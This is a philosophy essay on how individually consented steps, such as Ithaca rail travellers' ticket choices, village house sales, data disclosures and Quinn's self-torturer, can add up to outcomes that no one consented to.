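# Individually Consented Steps Whose Cumulative Outcome No One Consented To

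## What consent is, and when agreed steps can add up to a bad result

People can freely agree to each step of a process, and gain from each one, yet arrive at a result that none of them agreed to and many would have refused. Economists, lawyers and moral philosophers have all written about this problem, usually using different examples, such as shopping habits, employment contracts or the sale of land. The economist Alfred Kahn (1966) named it in *The tyranny of small decisions* and illustrated it with an example from the town where he taught.

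The passenger trains serving Ithaca, New York, were slow and uncomfortable, but they were the only transport that ran reliably in every season and in any weather. Many people drove, flew or took the bus when conditions were good, and went back to the train when conditions were bad. Their occasional tickets did not cover the cost of the service, and the railway closed it, in May 1959 according to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016). The commuters were dismayed. Each of them had only decided how to make one trip at a time, and no single ticket could have saved the trains, so it would have been odd to think about the railway's survival when choosing between the train and the bus. The railway had to decide whether to keep the whole service or close it, and no one had asked the travellers about that decision.

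Kahn proposed a test for whether such a closure is a market failure. Each resident asks himself how much he would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. If the pledge is larger than what he spent on tickets, his purchases understated what the service was worth to him. Kahn asked himself this and concluded that he would have pledged more than he spent, but his answer is thin evidence about the rest of Ithaca. The test also doesn't check whether the pledges would have added up to the cost of running the trains, which they must for the closure to count as a loss overall. The case therefore explains how a town could lose a service it would have paid to keep, but doesn't establish whether this happened in Ithaca.

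The same reasoning applies to much larger changes. In another of Kahn's examples, a visitor from outer space offers humanity a machine that would give each person the power of 200 horses, but would also kill 40,000 people a year and bring decaying inner cities and endless commuting. People might well have turned the visitor down, yet they got the same result by buying cars one at a time. *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, by the ecologist William Odum (1982), applies the idea to land and water. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half of the marshland on the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared as hundreds of small tracts were converted separately, and no one ever decided whether those coasts should keep their marshes.

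Kahn was not an enthusiast for having governments make the large decisions instead. He later ran the federal agency that regulated American airlines, and Joskow and Noll's *Alfred E. Kahn, 1917‐2010* describes him as believing that markets were imperfect but that policies meant to improve them often made things worse.

### Consent, choice and benefit

In moral philosophy, to consent is to waive a claim. A claim is a right that one person holds against another, and it puts the other person under a duty. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) gives the example of a borrowed car. The owner has a claim that her friend not take it. When she says he may drive it to the airport, she waives that claim for that trip, and he no longer wrongs her by driving it there. Philosophers disagree about whether she must tell him or whether deciding is enough, but they largely agree that consent releases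 him from the duty.

Consent normally changes rights only between the two parties and only for the act in question (Millum and Bromwich 2018, *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*). A patient who lets her doctor draw blood has not let anyone else do so, nor has she let the doctor hug her. The acts, persons and conditions that a consent covers make up its scope, and Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, says that what determines this scope is still debated in the field. A consented act can also be wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with the person who consented. In Renzo's example, the loan may be wrong because the trip is unimportant and the owner's family badly needs the car that week. The family members are outsiders to the loan, since it affects them but they are not parties to it.

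Consent has this effect only if it is valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* sets out the usual conditions for medicine, which are that the person is competent to decide, has adequate information and acts voluntarily. *Consent* (Simmons 1998) adds a limit on what people can validly consent to, since most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave, even if the person made it willingly.

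How much information consent requires matters a good deal for long chains of agreements. Millum and Bromwich require only that a person understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. By that standard, her consent to one step can be valid even if she has no idea where a hundred such steps lead. *Contentment is not consent*, an article on the confinement of disabled people, attributes a stricter view to Dougherty, that the person must have understood the relevant information, including the risks, benefits and alternatives. If the relevant risks include what happens when everyone else signs too, many everyday agreements would fail this standard.

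Most philosophers define coercion, roughly, as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than she is, or than she should be, unless she consents. Having only bad options is different from being coerced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. Some philosophers hold that his consent is involuntary because he has no decent alternative. But a rich patient whose only alternative to a very unpleasant drug is death has no decent alternative either, and hardly anyone thinks her doctor acts wrongly by giving her the drug. The dispute is still open, because some writers think such situations weaken voluntariness without destroying it. It matters for cumulative processes because the later steps often come after the good alternatives have gone.

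Choice is a looser notion than consent. To choose is to pick one of the available options, which a person can do while disliking all of them. An Ithaca traveller who bought a bus ticket chose the bus over the train and consented to the bus company keeping her fare. Her choices helped to close the railway line, but she waived no right regarding the trains. She seems to have had no such right to waive, because the railway did not owe her a service in the way that her friend owes it to her not to take her car.

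Consent is also separate from benefit. A doctor who forces a blood transfusion on a competent Jehovah's Witness may save the patient's life and still wrong him. And a cancer patient can validly consent to an early drug trial that will very probably do him no good.

### The telescoping argument

This section uses four more terms. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one person better off and no one worse off, like the swap of a bicycle for a guitar that pleases both owners and affects nobody else. An externality is a gain or loss that a step causes to an outsider, such as the sleep that neighbours lose to a party. A person's refusal option is what they still have if they decline a step. While the trains still ran, for example, a traveller who turned down the bus had the train. Preferences are transitive when they carry over from one comparison to the next, so someone with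 transitive preferences who rates the train at least as good as the bus, and the bus at least as good as walking, also rates the train at least as good as walking. Rating one option "at least as good" as another includes being indifferent between them.

There is a short argument that agreed steps cannot add up to a loss, provided each step is harmless. Write W(0) for a person's welfare at the start and W(k) for her welfare after step k. Then, over n steps,

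W(n) − W(0) = [W(1) − W(0)] + [W(2) − W(1)] + … + [W(n) − W(n−1)].

Every middle term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel and leave only the difference between the end and the start. If no bracket is negative, the total is not negative either. The argument also works without numbers. If her preferences are stable and transitive, and she rates each state at least as good as the one before it, then she rates the end at least as good as the start. The same is true of each person, so any finite chain of Pareto improvements is itself a Pareto improvement.

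The word "finite" is needed because an endless series of steps can have a bad result even if each step is an improvement. If a wine gets better every day, so that its owner always does better by waiting one more day, the owner never drinks it.

The argument is valid, so if a chain of agreed steps leaves someone worse off than at the start, one of the premises must be false. The premises concern welfare and preference, not consent, and a person's agreement is used only as evidence that a step did her no harm.

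The conclusion is also modest, since it compares the end only with the start. Kahn worried about missed alternatives too. If some of the money that went into roads and air travel had been available to improve the railways, consumers might individually have chosen trains often enough to produce a different mix of transport. That mix could have been better than the actual one, even if cars left everyone better off than before.

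### How real cases escape it

Indifference between neighboring steps may not carry over to the whole series. A coffee drinker cannot taste the difference that one grain of sugar makes, so in a row of a thousand cups, each with one grain more than the last, she is indifferent between each cup and the next. But she is not indifferent between the first cup and the thousandth, which is undrinkable. A group can also lack transitive preferences even when every member has them. Suppose three equal factions must set a meeting for nine, ten or eleven o'clock. One ranks the hours 9, 10, 11, another 11, 9, 10, and the last 10, 11, 9. A majority prefers nine to ten, a majority prefers ten to eleven, and a majority prefers eleven to nine. A series of majority votes could therefore move the meeting from eleven to ten, then to nine, and back to eleven.

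When agreed steps add up to a bad result, the most common reason is probably that each step harms people who weren't party to it. Suppose that 100 people rely on the Ithaca train in winter. Each person who switches to driving in summer gains a dollar's worth of convenience, but the railway loses revenue, and the worse winter service that results costs each of the other 99 people two cents. Once all 100 have switched, each has gained $1.00 from her own step and lost $1.98 from everyone else's, so each is 98 cents worse off. Each person consented to her own step and was right to think she gained by it, but the premise that no step harms anyone was false from the start, because every step made 99 other people slightly worse off. The premise looked true because two cents is easy to ignore, and philosophers dispute whether a loss too small to notice is a loss at all.

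Calling a step "beneficial" can obscure a change of baseline. Suppose a traveller values a trip by train at 10 and a trip by car at 8, so she takes the train. Other people then stop using the railway and, as Kahn describes, capital and good managers become harder to attract and the service deteriorates. The train is now worth 5 to her, and driving, on busier roads, is worth 7, so she switches to the car. She gains 2 compared with refusing to switch and staying on the train, but she is still 3 worse off than when she started. No one has threatened her, so this is not coercion on the usual definition. Other people's steps caused the loss between her two decisions, so an assessment of only the moment when she agrees will miss it.

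Finally, the options or the preferences may change along the way. Each time a traveller chooses the bus over the train, she makes it slightly less likely that the train will be available later. If she thinks only about today's trip, she does not count this as a loss, because she will not need the train until it snows. If the train service then ends for good, or costs too much to restore, the result is lock-in. Changes in preferences affect the sum itself, because its middle terms cancel only if W(1) is the same number at the end of one step as at the beginning of the next. If a man moves to a suburb and grows to love driving, he values the same town differently before and after, so the terms no longer cancel. He may end up content with a place that he would have rejected at the start, and the sum does not determine which of his two sets of preferences should count.

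### Three complaints about an outcome

Someone who objects to a cumulative outcome may mean that it is worse for everyone, as it is for the 100 winter passengers. We hardly need a theory of consent to explain what went wrong in their case, because all of them would be better off if they had been able to bind themselves to keep using the train.

More often an outcome is worse for some people and better for others, as it probably was in the real Ithaca. When the train service closed, a resident with a good car who never took the train lost little, but a resident who could not drive lost her dependable way out of town in winter. Her complaint is about who bears the loss. Kahn's pledges would not settle that complaint even if someone had collected them, because how much people can pledge depends on how much they have.

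The complaint that relies most on consent is that no one agreed to an outcome, even if it is worse for no one. Imagine an island village where every household, one after another, sells its house to a hotel company at a price it is glad to get. The families all do well on the mainland and no one else is affected, but the village no longer exists. A former resident objects that the residents never decided to end it. The telescoping argument does not address her complaint, because she does not claim to be worse off. Pointing out that everyone seems happy does not address it either, because being content with an arrangement is different from having authorised it. *Contentment is not consent* argues for this distinction in the case of people who cannot give valid consent at all.

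Still, the villager's complaint needs more support. Many large outcomes seem acceptable without anyone's individual consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of changes to traffic rules, which can greatly alter accident rates but which no one thinks require each citizen's agreement. If consent is the waiver of a claim, she has to say what claim the end of the village infringed, and a claim that her neighbours not sell their own houses is hard to defend. Perhaps she wanted a vote, which is different from a waiver. Someone may also reply that she did agree, because the end of the village consisted only of the sales and every seller agreed to sell. That reply depends on agglomeration, the inference that someone who consents to A and consents to B also consents to A and B together. Here it faces the further problem that she consented only to her own sale.

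## Whether agreeing to each step is agreeing to the result

Suppose someone tells the villager that she agreed to the end of her village because every seller agreed to sell. They could be relying on any of three inferences. The first is agglomeration, which combines one person's separate consents into consent to the whole. The second is that because each person consented to their own step, someone consented to the whole pattern. The third is that because she chose one of the options she had, she accepted that set of options. All three are invalid, but for different reasons.

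### One person, two agreements

Agglomeration, the inference from consent to each step to consent to all of them together, is not valid in general. For example, a woman owns a car and a bicycle and needs one of them to get to work, so she is happy to lend either today, but not both. She agrees to lend Ann the car, then forgets and tells Ben he can take the bicycle. She has consented to each loan but not to losing both vehicles, and she would have refused anyone who asked for both.

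This example supports only a limited conclusion. When Ann drives off and Ben cycles away, neither wrongs the owner, because each has her permission, even though she never agreed to the combination. But if one friend had collected both permissions separately, knowing that the owner needed to get to work, he could hardly defend himself by pointing out that she had agreed to each loan.

The owner at least knew that she didn't want to lose both vehicles, but people often can't know what a combination will do. Suppose a cardiologist and a dentist each prescribe a drug that is safe alone, but the two drugs together cause internal bleeding. The patient hears an accurate account of each drug and agrees to take it. Neither account mentions bleeding, because only the combination causes it, so she could remember both accounts perfectly and still not know that taking both drugs would make her bleed.

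Agreeing to each step does not necessarily mean agreeing to the result. Some properties of a whole follow from the same properties of its parts. *Data Protection’s Composition Problem*, an article on privacy law, gives the example of prices, where four $50 chairs and a $200 table cost $400. Consent is more like fitting furniture into a room. A bed, a desk and a dresser that cover 54 square feet between them may not fit into a bedroom of 70 square feet.

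Hodges (2020), in *Consent and Concepts*, collects similar failures. Someone may agree to have her hair dyed and agree to have her face painted without agreeing to both together, which would be too much. She may accept a wage without consenting to live in a money economy. Hodges explains these cases by treating consent, like preference, as always being for one thing rather than certain others. Let F(X) be the situations in which a person gives up her right to object when she consents to X rather than to the alternatives. Her consent to X then includes consent to Y if every situation in F(Y) is also in F(X) and what she communicated covers those situations too. When the owner agreed to lend the car, the alternative was keeping both vehicles at home. A day with both gone is not clearly among the situations she agreed to, so her agreement to lend the car does not guarantee that she consented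 to it.

Hodges offers this only as a preliminary model. If a day with both vehicles gone falls outside F(car), then Ben's leaving on the bicycle restores the owner's right to object to Ann, even though Ann is already on the motorway and has done nothing new. It seems better to say that Ann's permission stands and that the owner has been unlucky or careless.

### Many people, one agreement each

If forty households in a village each sell their house, every sale has a consenting seller, but it doesn't follow that anyone consented to all forty sales. "They all agreed" can mean that each household agreed to its own sale, or that the households agreed together to end the village. The second would require someone to have asked them whether they wanted to end it.

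The forty consents do not add up to consent to the overall result, because each covers only one company's purchase of one house. No household had a claim over its neighbours' houses that it could have waived.

The hotel company may still have agreed to the whole pattern, since it signed all forty contracts and probably planned to. But its agreement to the end of the village can't replace the residents' agreement, just as a borrower's willingness to take both vehicles can't replace the owner's willingness to lend them.

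### The choice and the menu

The American legal scholar Richard Posner argued in 1981 that someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has consented to the loss, provided there was no fraud or duress. He used the same idea to justify institutions. Since it is impractical to ask everybody for express consent to an institution, he reasoned, we should be satisfied with implied or hypothetical consent, which we can work out from the choices people make. Peter (2004) directs her main criticism at this argument in *Choice, Consent, and the Legitimacy of Market Transactions*.

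1. A person's choice shows, at most, how she ranks the options that are open to her.
2. That ranking contains no judgement about the conditions that produced the options, such as the distribution of wealth or the rules of the labour market.
3. Consent to an institution involves a judgement about exactly those conditions, namely that they are acceptable.
4. So a choice among the options is not, by itself, consent to the institution behind them.
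5. Consent makes an institution legitimate only where there is no coercion, and the bare possibility of refusing an offer does not rule out coercion, because the refusal option may be unacceptable.
6. So market transactions do not legitimate themselves, and the conditions under which people choose need a justification of their own.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and one of Peter's examples supports it well. Two people receive the same job offer. One thinks the social arrangements behind it are unfair, and the other has no objection to them. Both may accept the job, so an observer who sees only the acceptances can't tell which person objects.

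Peter argues that people who stay in an arrangement may still object to it, because leaving is often impossible or too burdensome. She is responding to a possible defense of Posner, that people who object will leave. People also need what the economist Albert Hirschman called voice, a way to try to change a bad situation instead of leaving it. She does not claim that all market choices are coerced, or that choices don't matter.

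The fifth premise is more open to dispute, because it needs a standard for when a refusal option is unacceptable. Preferring a different menu can't be enough, since nearly everyone can imagine a better deal. Peter's standard, which she takes from John Rawls, is whether the constraints have a justification that the person accepts. On this view, a worker who must take bad conditions only because employers discriminate against her is coerced, but a worker who dislikes an equal-opportunity law and accepts the procedure that produced it is not. Someone could reject this standard and still accept the first four premises, which are enough to show that choosing from a menu doesn't imply consenting to the menu itself.

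Posner is more convincing about the lottery itself. The buyer knows that her ticket will probably lose, and she gives up her claim to the money whatever the draw, so she has no complaint if she loses. But losing is one of the possible outcomes of what she bought, whereas a railway line closing is not an outcome of a bus ticket in the same way, because it depends on what thousands of other travellers do. And even the lottery buyer has not endorsed the government's decision to raise money from lotteries, which she may think is a disgrace.

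Cumulative processes complicate Peter's argument. She is mostly concerned with menus of options that people inherit, whereas the travellers of Ithaca shaped their own menu by driving in good weather. This doesn't mean that a traveller can't object to the menu, because no single traveller made it. Concluding that she accepted it because they made it together would again rely on the inference across people, which fails.

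### How far a single consent reaches

Philosophers often say that people consent to acts under a description. In one of Hodges's cases, a police officer suspects a student of selling drugs but has too little evidence for a warrant, so he tells her there may be a bomb in her apartment. She consents to a search, and he finds drugs. There was only one search, but it seems natural to say she consented to it as a search for a bomb and not as a search for drugs.

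It is less clear what determines the scope of a consent. *The Permissive Intention Principle*, a chapter of Tom Dougherty's book *The Scope of Consent*, sets out the view that it depends on what the person intends to permit. Her intention divides the possible interactions into those she means to allow and those she doesn't, so the view can be stated without referring to descriptions. Dougherty ends up defending a different view, which Ichikawa (2022) sets out and criticises in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*. On this view, an act is within the scope of a consent only if the evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that the person intends to permit it. That evidence includes whatever the other party would learn by making the enquiries he ought to make.

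Ichikawa objects to Dougherty's view with the case of a man who asks to meet friends in someone's back yard. The owner nods and says yes, but a passing train drowns out the words. On Dougherty's view, the man doesn't yet have permission to bring his friends. Ichikawa thinks he does have permission, and that he has a separate duty to check.

It is harder to say whether consent covers consequences that a person foresees. If a patient agrees to a blood test knowing it will leave a bruise, her consent surely covers the bruise, because the nurse can't take the blood without causing it. But some consequences come about only through further acts by other people. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whom Hodges quotes, warned that consent may not extend to the likely results of what someone agrees to. A household that sells to the hotel company, fully expecting its neighbours to sell too, foresees the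 end of the village but has consented only to the sale of its own house.

The dispute between the two views of scope may matter less for cumulative outcomes than it seems. Both views concern what one person permits another to do, and the company does not end the village in any single purchase. Hodges's account is broader because it holds that people can consent to situations as well as acts. On that account, a household could in principle consent to a future without the village, but consenting to the sale of a house would not be enough.

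### Privacy: the inference no one agreed to

Personal data is probably the clearest real example of people agreeing to each step but not to the result. Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, points out that many privacy harms arise when someone combines pieces of data that different organisations have gathered over time. He calls this the aggregation problem. For example, a woman may let a map app record that she goes to the same address every Tuesday morning, and let a shop record that she has started buying headscarves. Each disclosure makes sense when she makes it, but together they suggest that she is having chemotherapy, which she never revealed.

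In a longer version, Solove imagines someone who discloses 50,000 facts over ten years and suffers no harm. She then discloses one more, equally innocuous fact, and a recently written algorithm combines it with facts from years before to reveal something damaging. It is hard to say which disclosure was the mistake, because the harm from each one depended on the others and on an algorithm that did not exist when she made most of them. Solove adds that the new fact could also help her, for example by revealing that she is at risk of a serious disease.

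A puzzle in *Data Protection's Composition Problem* shows how quickly harmless facts can combine. A man doesn't want to tell a census taker the ages of his three daughters. He says only that the ages multiply to 36 and add up to 13, and then mentions that he must take his oldest to her piano lesson. Eight sets of whole-number ages multiply to 36, but only two of those add up to 13: 1, 6, 6 and 2, 2, 9. Only the second has a single oldest child, so the daughters are 2, 2 and 9. The father chose to make each remark, but together they revealed the ages he wanted to keep private.

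Experts also misjudge such combinations. The same article reports that in 2018 researchers used only the published tables of the 2010 US census to reconstruct the exact sex, age, race, ethnicity and location of 46% of the population. By linking these records to commercial databases, they correctly identified 52 million people. In its previous test of this kind, the Census Bureau had estimated that 0.0038% of people were at risk. This suggests how little an ordinary shopper can foresee, although it isn't a failure of consent, since Americans must answer the census by law. In *Murky Consent* (2024), Solove writes that after more than 25 years of studying privacy, he can't confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell.

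When the steps involve different people, agreement to each step also doesn't imply that everyone affected agreed to the result. According to *Data Protection's Composition Problem*, researchers have worked out the sexual preferences of Facebook users from what other people disclosed, without looking at anything those users shared. A user could therefore refuse every step and still be subject to the result.

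Such an inference doesn't necessarily wrong anyone. A neighbour who sees cough syrup and tissues in a woman's shopping basket needs no permission to conclude that she has a cold. Brookings' *Databuse* observes that much of this data records events in public, such as driving through a toll booth, and that the word "privacy" fits the resulting sense of violation less and less well. The aggregation problem shows that people have not consented to fact 3. To show that they have been wronged, we must also show that they have a claim against someone's deriving or using it. European law provides something close to such a claim, since the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent for each particular purpose.

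More frequent requests for consent mostly produce more separate consents. Solove compares the result to the situation of a student whose five or six teachers each assign a reasonable amount of reading for the same evening, which adds up to too much.

### Carrying on once the pattern is known

Agreeing to each step may fall short of agreeing to the result only when people don't foresee the result. Most people have now heard that companies combine data, and most of them still use the apps and loyalty cards. The residents of a village can see the hotel company's signs going up. If people know where the steps lead and keep taking them, it seems fair to say that they have tacitly accepted the result, as a dinner guest who stays after the card game starts accepts that there will be cards. American privacy law often treats consent this way. Under what Solove calls the notice-and-choice approach,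 a company posts a notice, and the law treats people who keep doing business with it as having consented. The GDPR, by contrast, does not accept inaction as consent.

Some political philosophers have long argued that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), Hume replied that staying can express consent only if a person thinks the matter depends on his choice, and most people believe they owe allegiance by birth. He also argued that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives on his daily wages has no real choice to leave. Hume wrote that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, although others carried him aboard asleep and he would drown if he jumped off.

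The ship doesn't match our cases exactly, because the shopper and the villager were awake and took the early steps willingly. A better comparison would be a man who boards a docked ship to look around and then finds that it has sailed. He boarded by choice, but staying on board in mid-ocean doesn't show that he agreed to the voyage. Even if he knows where the ship is going, his staying counts as consent only while he can still get off.

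Hume's other condition, that the matter must depend on the person's choice, may be even more important here. A traveller's driving can show that she accepts the cost of petrol, but not that she accepts the closure of the railway line, since the line would close even if she stopped driving. Treating her as having agreed also has practical effects. Corren (2023) argues in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets* that consent rules move burdens from companies to individuals, who must gather the information, make the decision and bear the consequences.

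Hume accepted that tacit consent can be real, and thought its truest form was that of a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. Suppose a supermarket tells its customers, in a sentence they actually read, that it uses their loyalty cards to estimate their health. Prices are the same without a card, and if a customer leaves the scheme, the shop deletes her records and stops making estimates about her. A customer who understands this and keeps using her card is in much the same position as the foreigner, so the objection succeeds against her, and she can't later complain that she agreed only to a series of purchases.

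Her consent is weaker if shopping without the card becomes expensive, or if the supermarket can still estimate her health from her relatives' cards after she gives up her own. Even if neither happens, she has consented only to the estimate of her own health. If so many people use such cards that insurers begin to base everyone's premiums on them, that result doesn't depend on her choice, and her continued use of the card is not consent to it.

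## One person's sequence of choices: the self-torturer

In most of the cases so far, what happens to each person depends partly on what other people do. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, described a case in which only one person makes choices. A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting, and he gets $10,000 each time he does. He may never turn it down.

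The increments are so small that he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. He can check this at the start of each week by trying different settings before the dial goes back to where it was. But settings that are far apart feel different, and the highest ones are so painful that he would gladly give up his whole fortune to return to 0. If he advances every week, he reaches 1,000 after about 19 years, with $10 million and pain that never stops. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, points out that because the pain is constant, it need not be very intense at any one moment to ruin his life.

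It is fairly clear that he should take some of the money and stop while the pain is still slight. Ten advances would earn him $100,000, and most people would prefer that to stopping at either end of the dial. It is much harder to explain why he should stop at any particular setting, since one more advance always brings another $10,000 and no increase in pain that he can notice.

Quinn thought that most of us are in a similar position, since we like to eat but also care about our appearance. Williamson (2024), in *Managing Temptation*, gives the example of a writer who has a month to finish a paper and has just bought a video game. Each day he prefers to play for one more day and write for one day less, but he would rather not play at all than end the month with no paper.

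### The cycle in his preferences

Write A ≺ B for "he prefers B to A". The self-torturer's preferences are then

0 ≺ 1 ≺ 2 ≺ … ≺ 999 ≺ 1000 ≺ 0.

Each number stands for a setting and the money he has earned by the time he reaches it. Philosophers call such preferences cyclic, because following them from one option to the next leads back to the start. If he could turn the dial down, he might pay back all $10 million to return to 0, and then have the same reason as before to move to 1.

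If we consider only his comfort, he is like the coffee drinker who can't taste one more grain of sugar. He is indifferent between each setting and the next, but not between the first and the last. The payments make him prefer the higher setting at each step.

The telescoping argument doesn't work for these preferences. If his welfare W(n) at each setting matched his preferences, it would rise with every advance, so W(1000) would be greater than W(0). But he prefers 0 to 1,000, so W(0) would also be greater than W(1000), which is impossible. His tastes haven't changed and no one else has been harmed, so if all his preferences are reasonable, the argument is wrong to assume that preferences are transitive.

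### Whether some advance is a loss

Some people dispute that all his preferences are reasonable. Standard rational choice theory requires transitive preferences, and its defenders can reverse the telescoping argument. They can argue that if he is worse off at 1,000 than at 0, at least one advance must have made him worse off, and he was wrong to want it.

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, defend a reply of this kind, and Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, explain how it works. Suppose the self-torturer tries the settings many times, in different orders, and describes each with a label such as "not painful", "slightly painful" or "moderately painful". He describes 0 and 1,000 very differently, so somewhere between them the frequencies of his descriptions must change from one setting to the next. He might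 call one setting "moderately painful" in 3.7% of his trials and the next in 4%, and otherwise call both "slightly painful". This is evidence that the higher setting hurts a little more, even if he can't feel the difference when he compares them. He should therefore expect some extra pain from it, and at some point the extra pain will outweigh another $10,000.

A simple model by Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, shows how this could happen. Each payment is worth 5 units to the self-torturer, and the badness of the pain grows by about a third with each advance. At setting 10 he has money worth 50 units and about 18 units of pain. The next advance would add 5 units of money and almost 6 of pain, so he should stop at 10. By setting 16 he is worse off than when he started. With a thousand settings and less exact preferences, the best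 stopping point would be vague. Elson compares this to removing grains from a heap of sand. No single grain seems to make the difference between a heap and a non-heap, but some number of grains is clearly too few.

Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now, not about how often he would use some description. They also argue that the reply doesn't cover similar cases involving risk. Suppose each cigarette gives a smoker the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. She then faces the same trade-off every time, so under standard theory, she should smoke every cigarette or none. Yet it seems reasonable to smoke a few and then quit.

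Their other objection concerns single choices. A hypothetical man, Barry, has chronic back pain as bad as the pain at the setting where a self-torturer ought to stop. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse, and he knows they will never ask again. It seems he may accept. But standard theory implies that if the increase in pain isn't worth the money for the self-torturer, it isn't worth it for Barry either.

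Arntzenius and McCarthy seem right that some advances make the pain worse. If every setting felt exactly the same as the one before it, setting 1,000 would feel exactly the same as setting 0. The self-torturer's inability to tell neighbouring settings apart doesn't mean that they feel the same. But Elson admits that no one has fully solved the puzzle for increases that are truly imperceptible, since pain is bad only because of how it feels.

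### How he could stop

Quinn accepted the cycle and thought the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. To find one, he can compare settings that are far enough apart to feel different (0, 50, 100 and so on). Perhaps he prefers 300 to all the lower settings on this list but likes 350 less than one of them. He then plans to stop at 300. When he gets there he will prefer 301, but he expected that when he made the plan, so it gives him no new reason to change his mind.

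White objects that this doesn't explain what goes wrong if he never makes a plan. A man who assumes he will stop in time and ends up at 1,000 has broken no plan but has still made a serious mistake. White therefore proposes that the self-torturer may advance only if advancing could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the start, whether or not he made one. This test may be hard to apply. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, doubts that anyone at 0 could pick a good stopping point, because trying a setting doesn't reveal what it is like to live with that pain and that much money.

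Tenenbaum and Raffman think no plan is necessary. A man who plans to stop at 25 but goes on to 26, which is also acceptable and he prefers, doesn't seem irrational to them. They say that the self-torturer has a vague goal, a life fairly free of pain, and compare it to writing a book. An author can always read one more newspaper article and still finish her book, but if she always does so, she will never finish. Her mistake is the whole pattern, and reading any single article need not be a mistake. Similarly, the self-torturer may take any particular payment but not all of them, and his goal permits him to refuse some.

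White thinks this permission is too loose. Suppose a nearby nuclear plant is leaking radiation and you stay in your office to work on an article. You need writing sessions like this one to finish the article, but staying would be absurd, because it will probably shorten your life and you could easily work at home. An obvious rule against staying is that you should take a substantial gain whenever doing so makes no appreciable difference to your other goals. But under that rule, the self-torturer should also accept every $10,000.

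Chrisoula Andreou explains his mistake differently. In *The real puzzle of the self-torturer* (2015), she argues that it is misleading to say the puzzle is about rational choices leading him to something worse than his starting point. If his preferences are cyclic, then whichever setting he chooses, he would prefer another. At 10 he would prefer 11, and at 1,000 he would prefer 0. In her later book *Choosing Well*, she adds that people also sort their options into categories, such as terrible and fantastic. On her view, it is irrational for him to end up in a worse category than he could have reached, so he should stop somewhere in the fantastic range, even though he will always prefer the next setting.

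Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, objects that the self-torturer may not need the categories. He prefers setting 10 to setting 1,000, and also to every setting he likes less than 1,000, such as 999. A rule against choosing an option when another beats it in both these ways would exclude 1,000 using only his preferences. But Thoma agrees with Andreou that such a rule must apply to the whole series of choices, because he would break it by following his preference every week.

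Andreou's *Better than* (2019) also separates what a person rationally prefers from what is better. On this view, the self-torturer's preferences might be circular even though the facts about which setting is better for him are not. The telescoping argument would then hold for his welfare. Some advances would harm him even though it was reasonable to want them, so his agreement to an advance would be poor evidence that it was harmless.

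### What the operator owes him

Suppose the self-torturer reaches setting 1,000 and complains to the operator, the person who offered him the payments. The operator points out that he agreed a thousand times. He knew how each setting felt, and he could have refused in any week and kept the money he had already earned. By the usual standards, each consent was valid, so the operator never increased the current without permission.

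But he never agreed to exchange setting 0 for setting 1,000. Each time he agreed only to move up one setting rather than stay where he was, and he would have refused the whole exchange if the operator had offered it. The operator also can't blame the result on other people, having collected every permission and been able to see what they would add up to. By contrast, when Ann borrowed the car and Ben the bicycle, neither was responsible for leaving the owner without both.

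If the operator disclosed everything at the start, including the pain at 1,000, the complaint is still weak. White argues that people are responsible for a whole course of action, not just for each part of it, when they could have planned for it and should have known that some plans were bad. The self-torturer meets this condition unless Budolfson is right that he couldn't judge the higher settings in advance. Even then, he could have stopped once the pain began to trouble him. Unlike the Ithaca travellers, he could have prevented the result by himself.

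An operator who discloses everything can still take advantage of the self-torturer by offering small steps. If the self-torturer would refuse $500,000 to go from setting 300 to 350 in one move, but would accept $10,000 for each of the fifty steps, the operator can get him to 350 by offering one setting at a time. An operator who chooses small steps for that reason treats him badly, even if every offer is honest.

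Suppose he also tells the operator that he wants to stop at 300, and the operator keeps making offers. Whether this wrongs him may depend on why he gives in. Andreou (2023), in *Self-Defeating Self-Governance*, holds that people can defeat their own values without anything alien guiding them. Williamson thinks someone who abandons a good plan in this way is acting on a temptation he doesn't identify with. If Williamson is right, the operator is exploiting a motive the man rejects, and it seems reasonable to expect the operator to respect the man's limit.

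An operator could describe only the next step. Every week he would say truthfully that the increase will be imperceptible and permanent and that it pays $10,000, but he wouldn't mention that he will be back the next week. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe an "amnesiac self-torturer" who forgets the earlier steps, believes an accident caused his pain and has no reason to expect more offers. He ends up in the same agony, but each of his choices seems rational given what he knew.

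If a person needs to understand only what he is consenting to, the self-torturer's consents may all be valid, but he can still complain that the operator should have warned him that more offers were coming. That information matters to his decision about the current offer. Barry may accept his one injection because no others will follow, whereas someone facing a thousand offers has to stop somewhere. The self-torturer's freedom to refuse later offers does not answer his complaint, because a man who thinks every offer is the last has no reason to set himself a limit.

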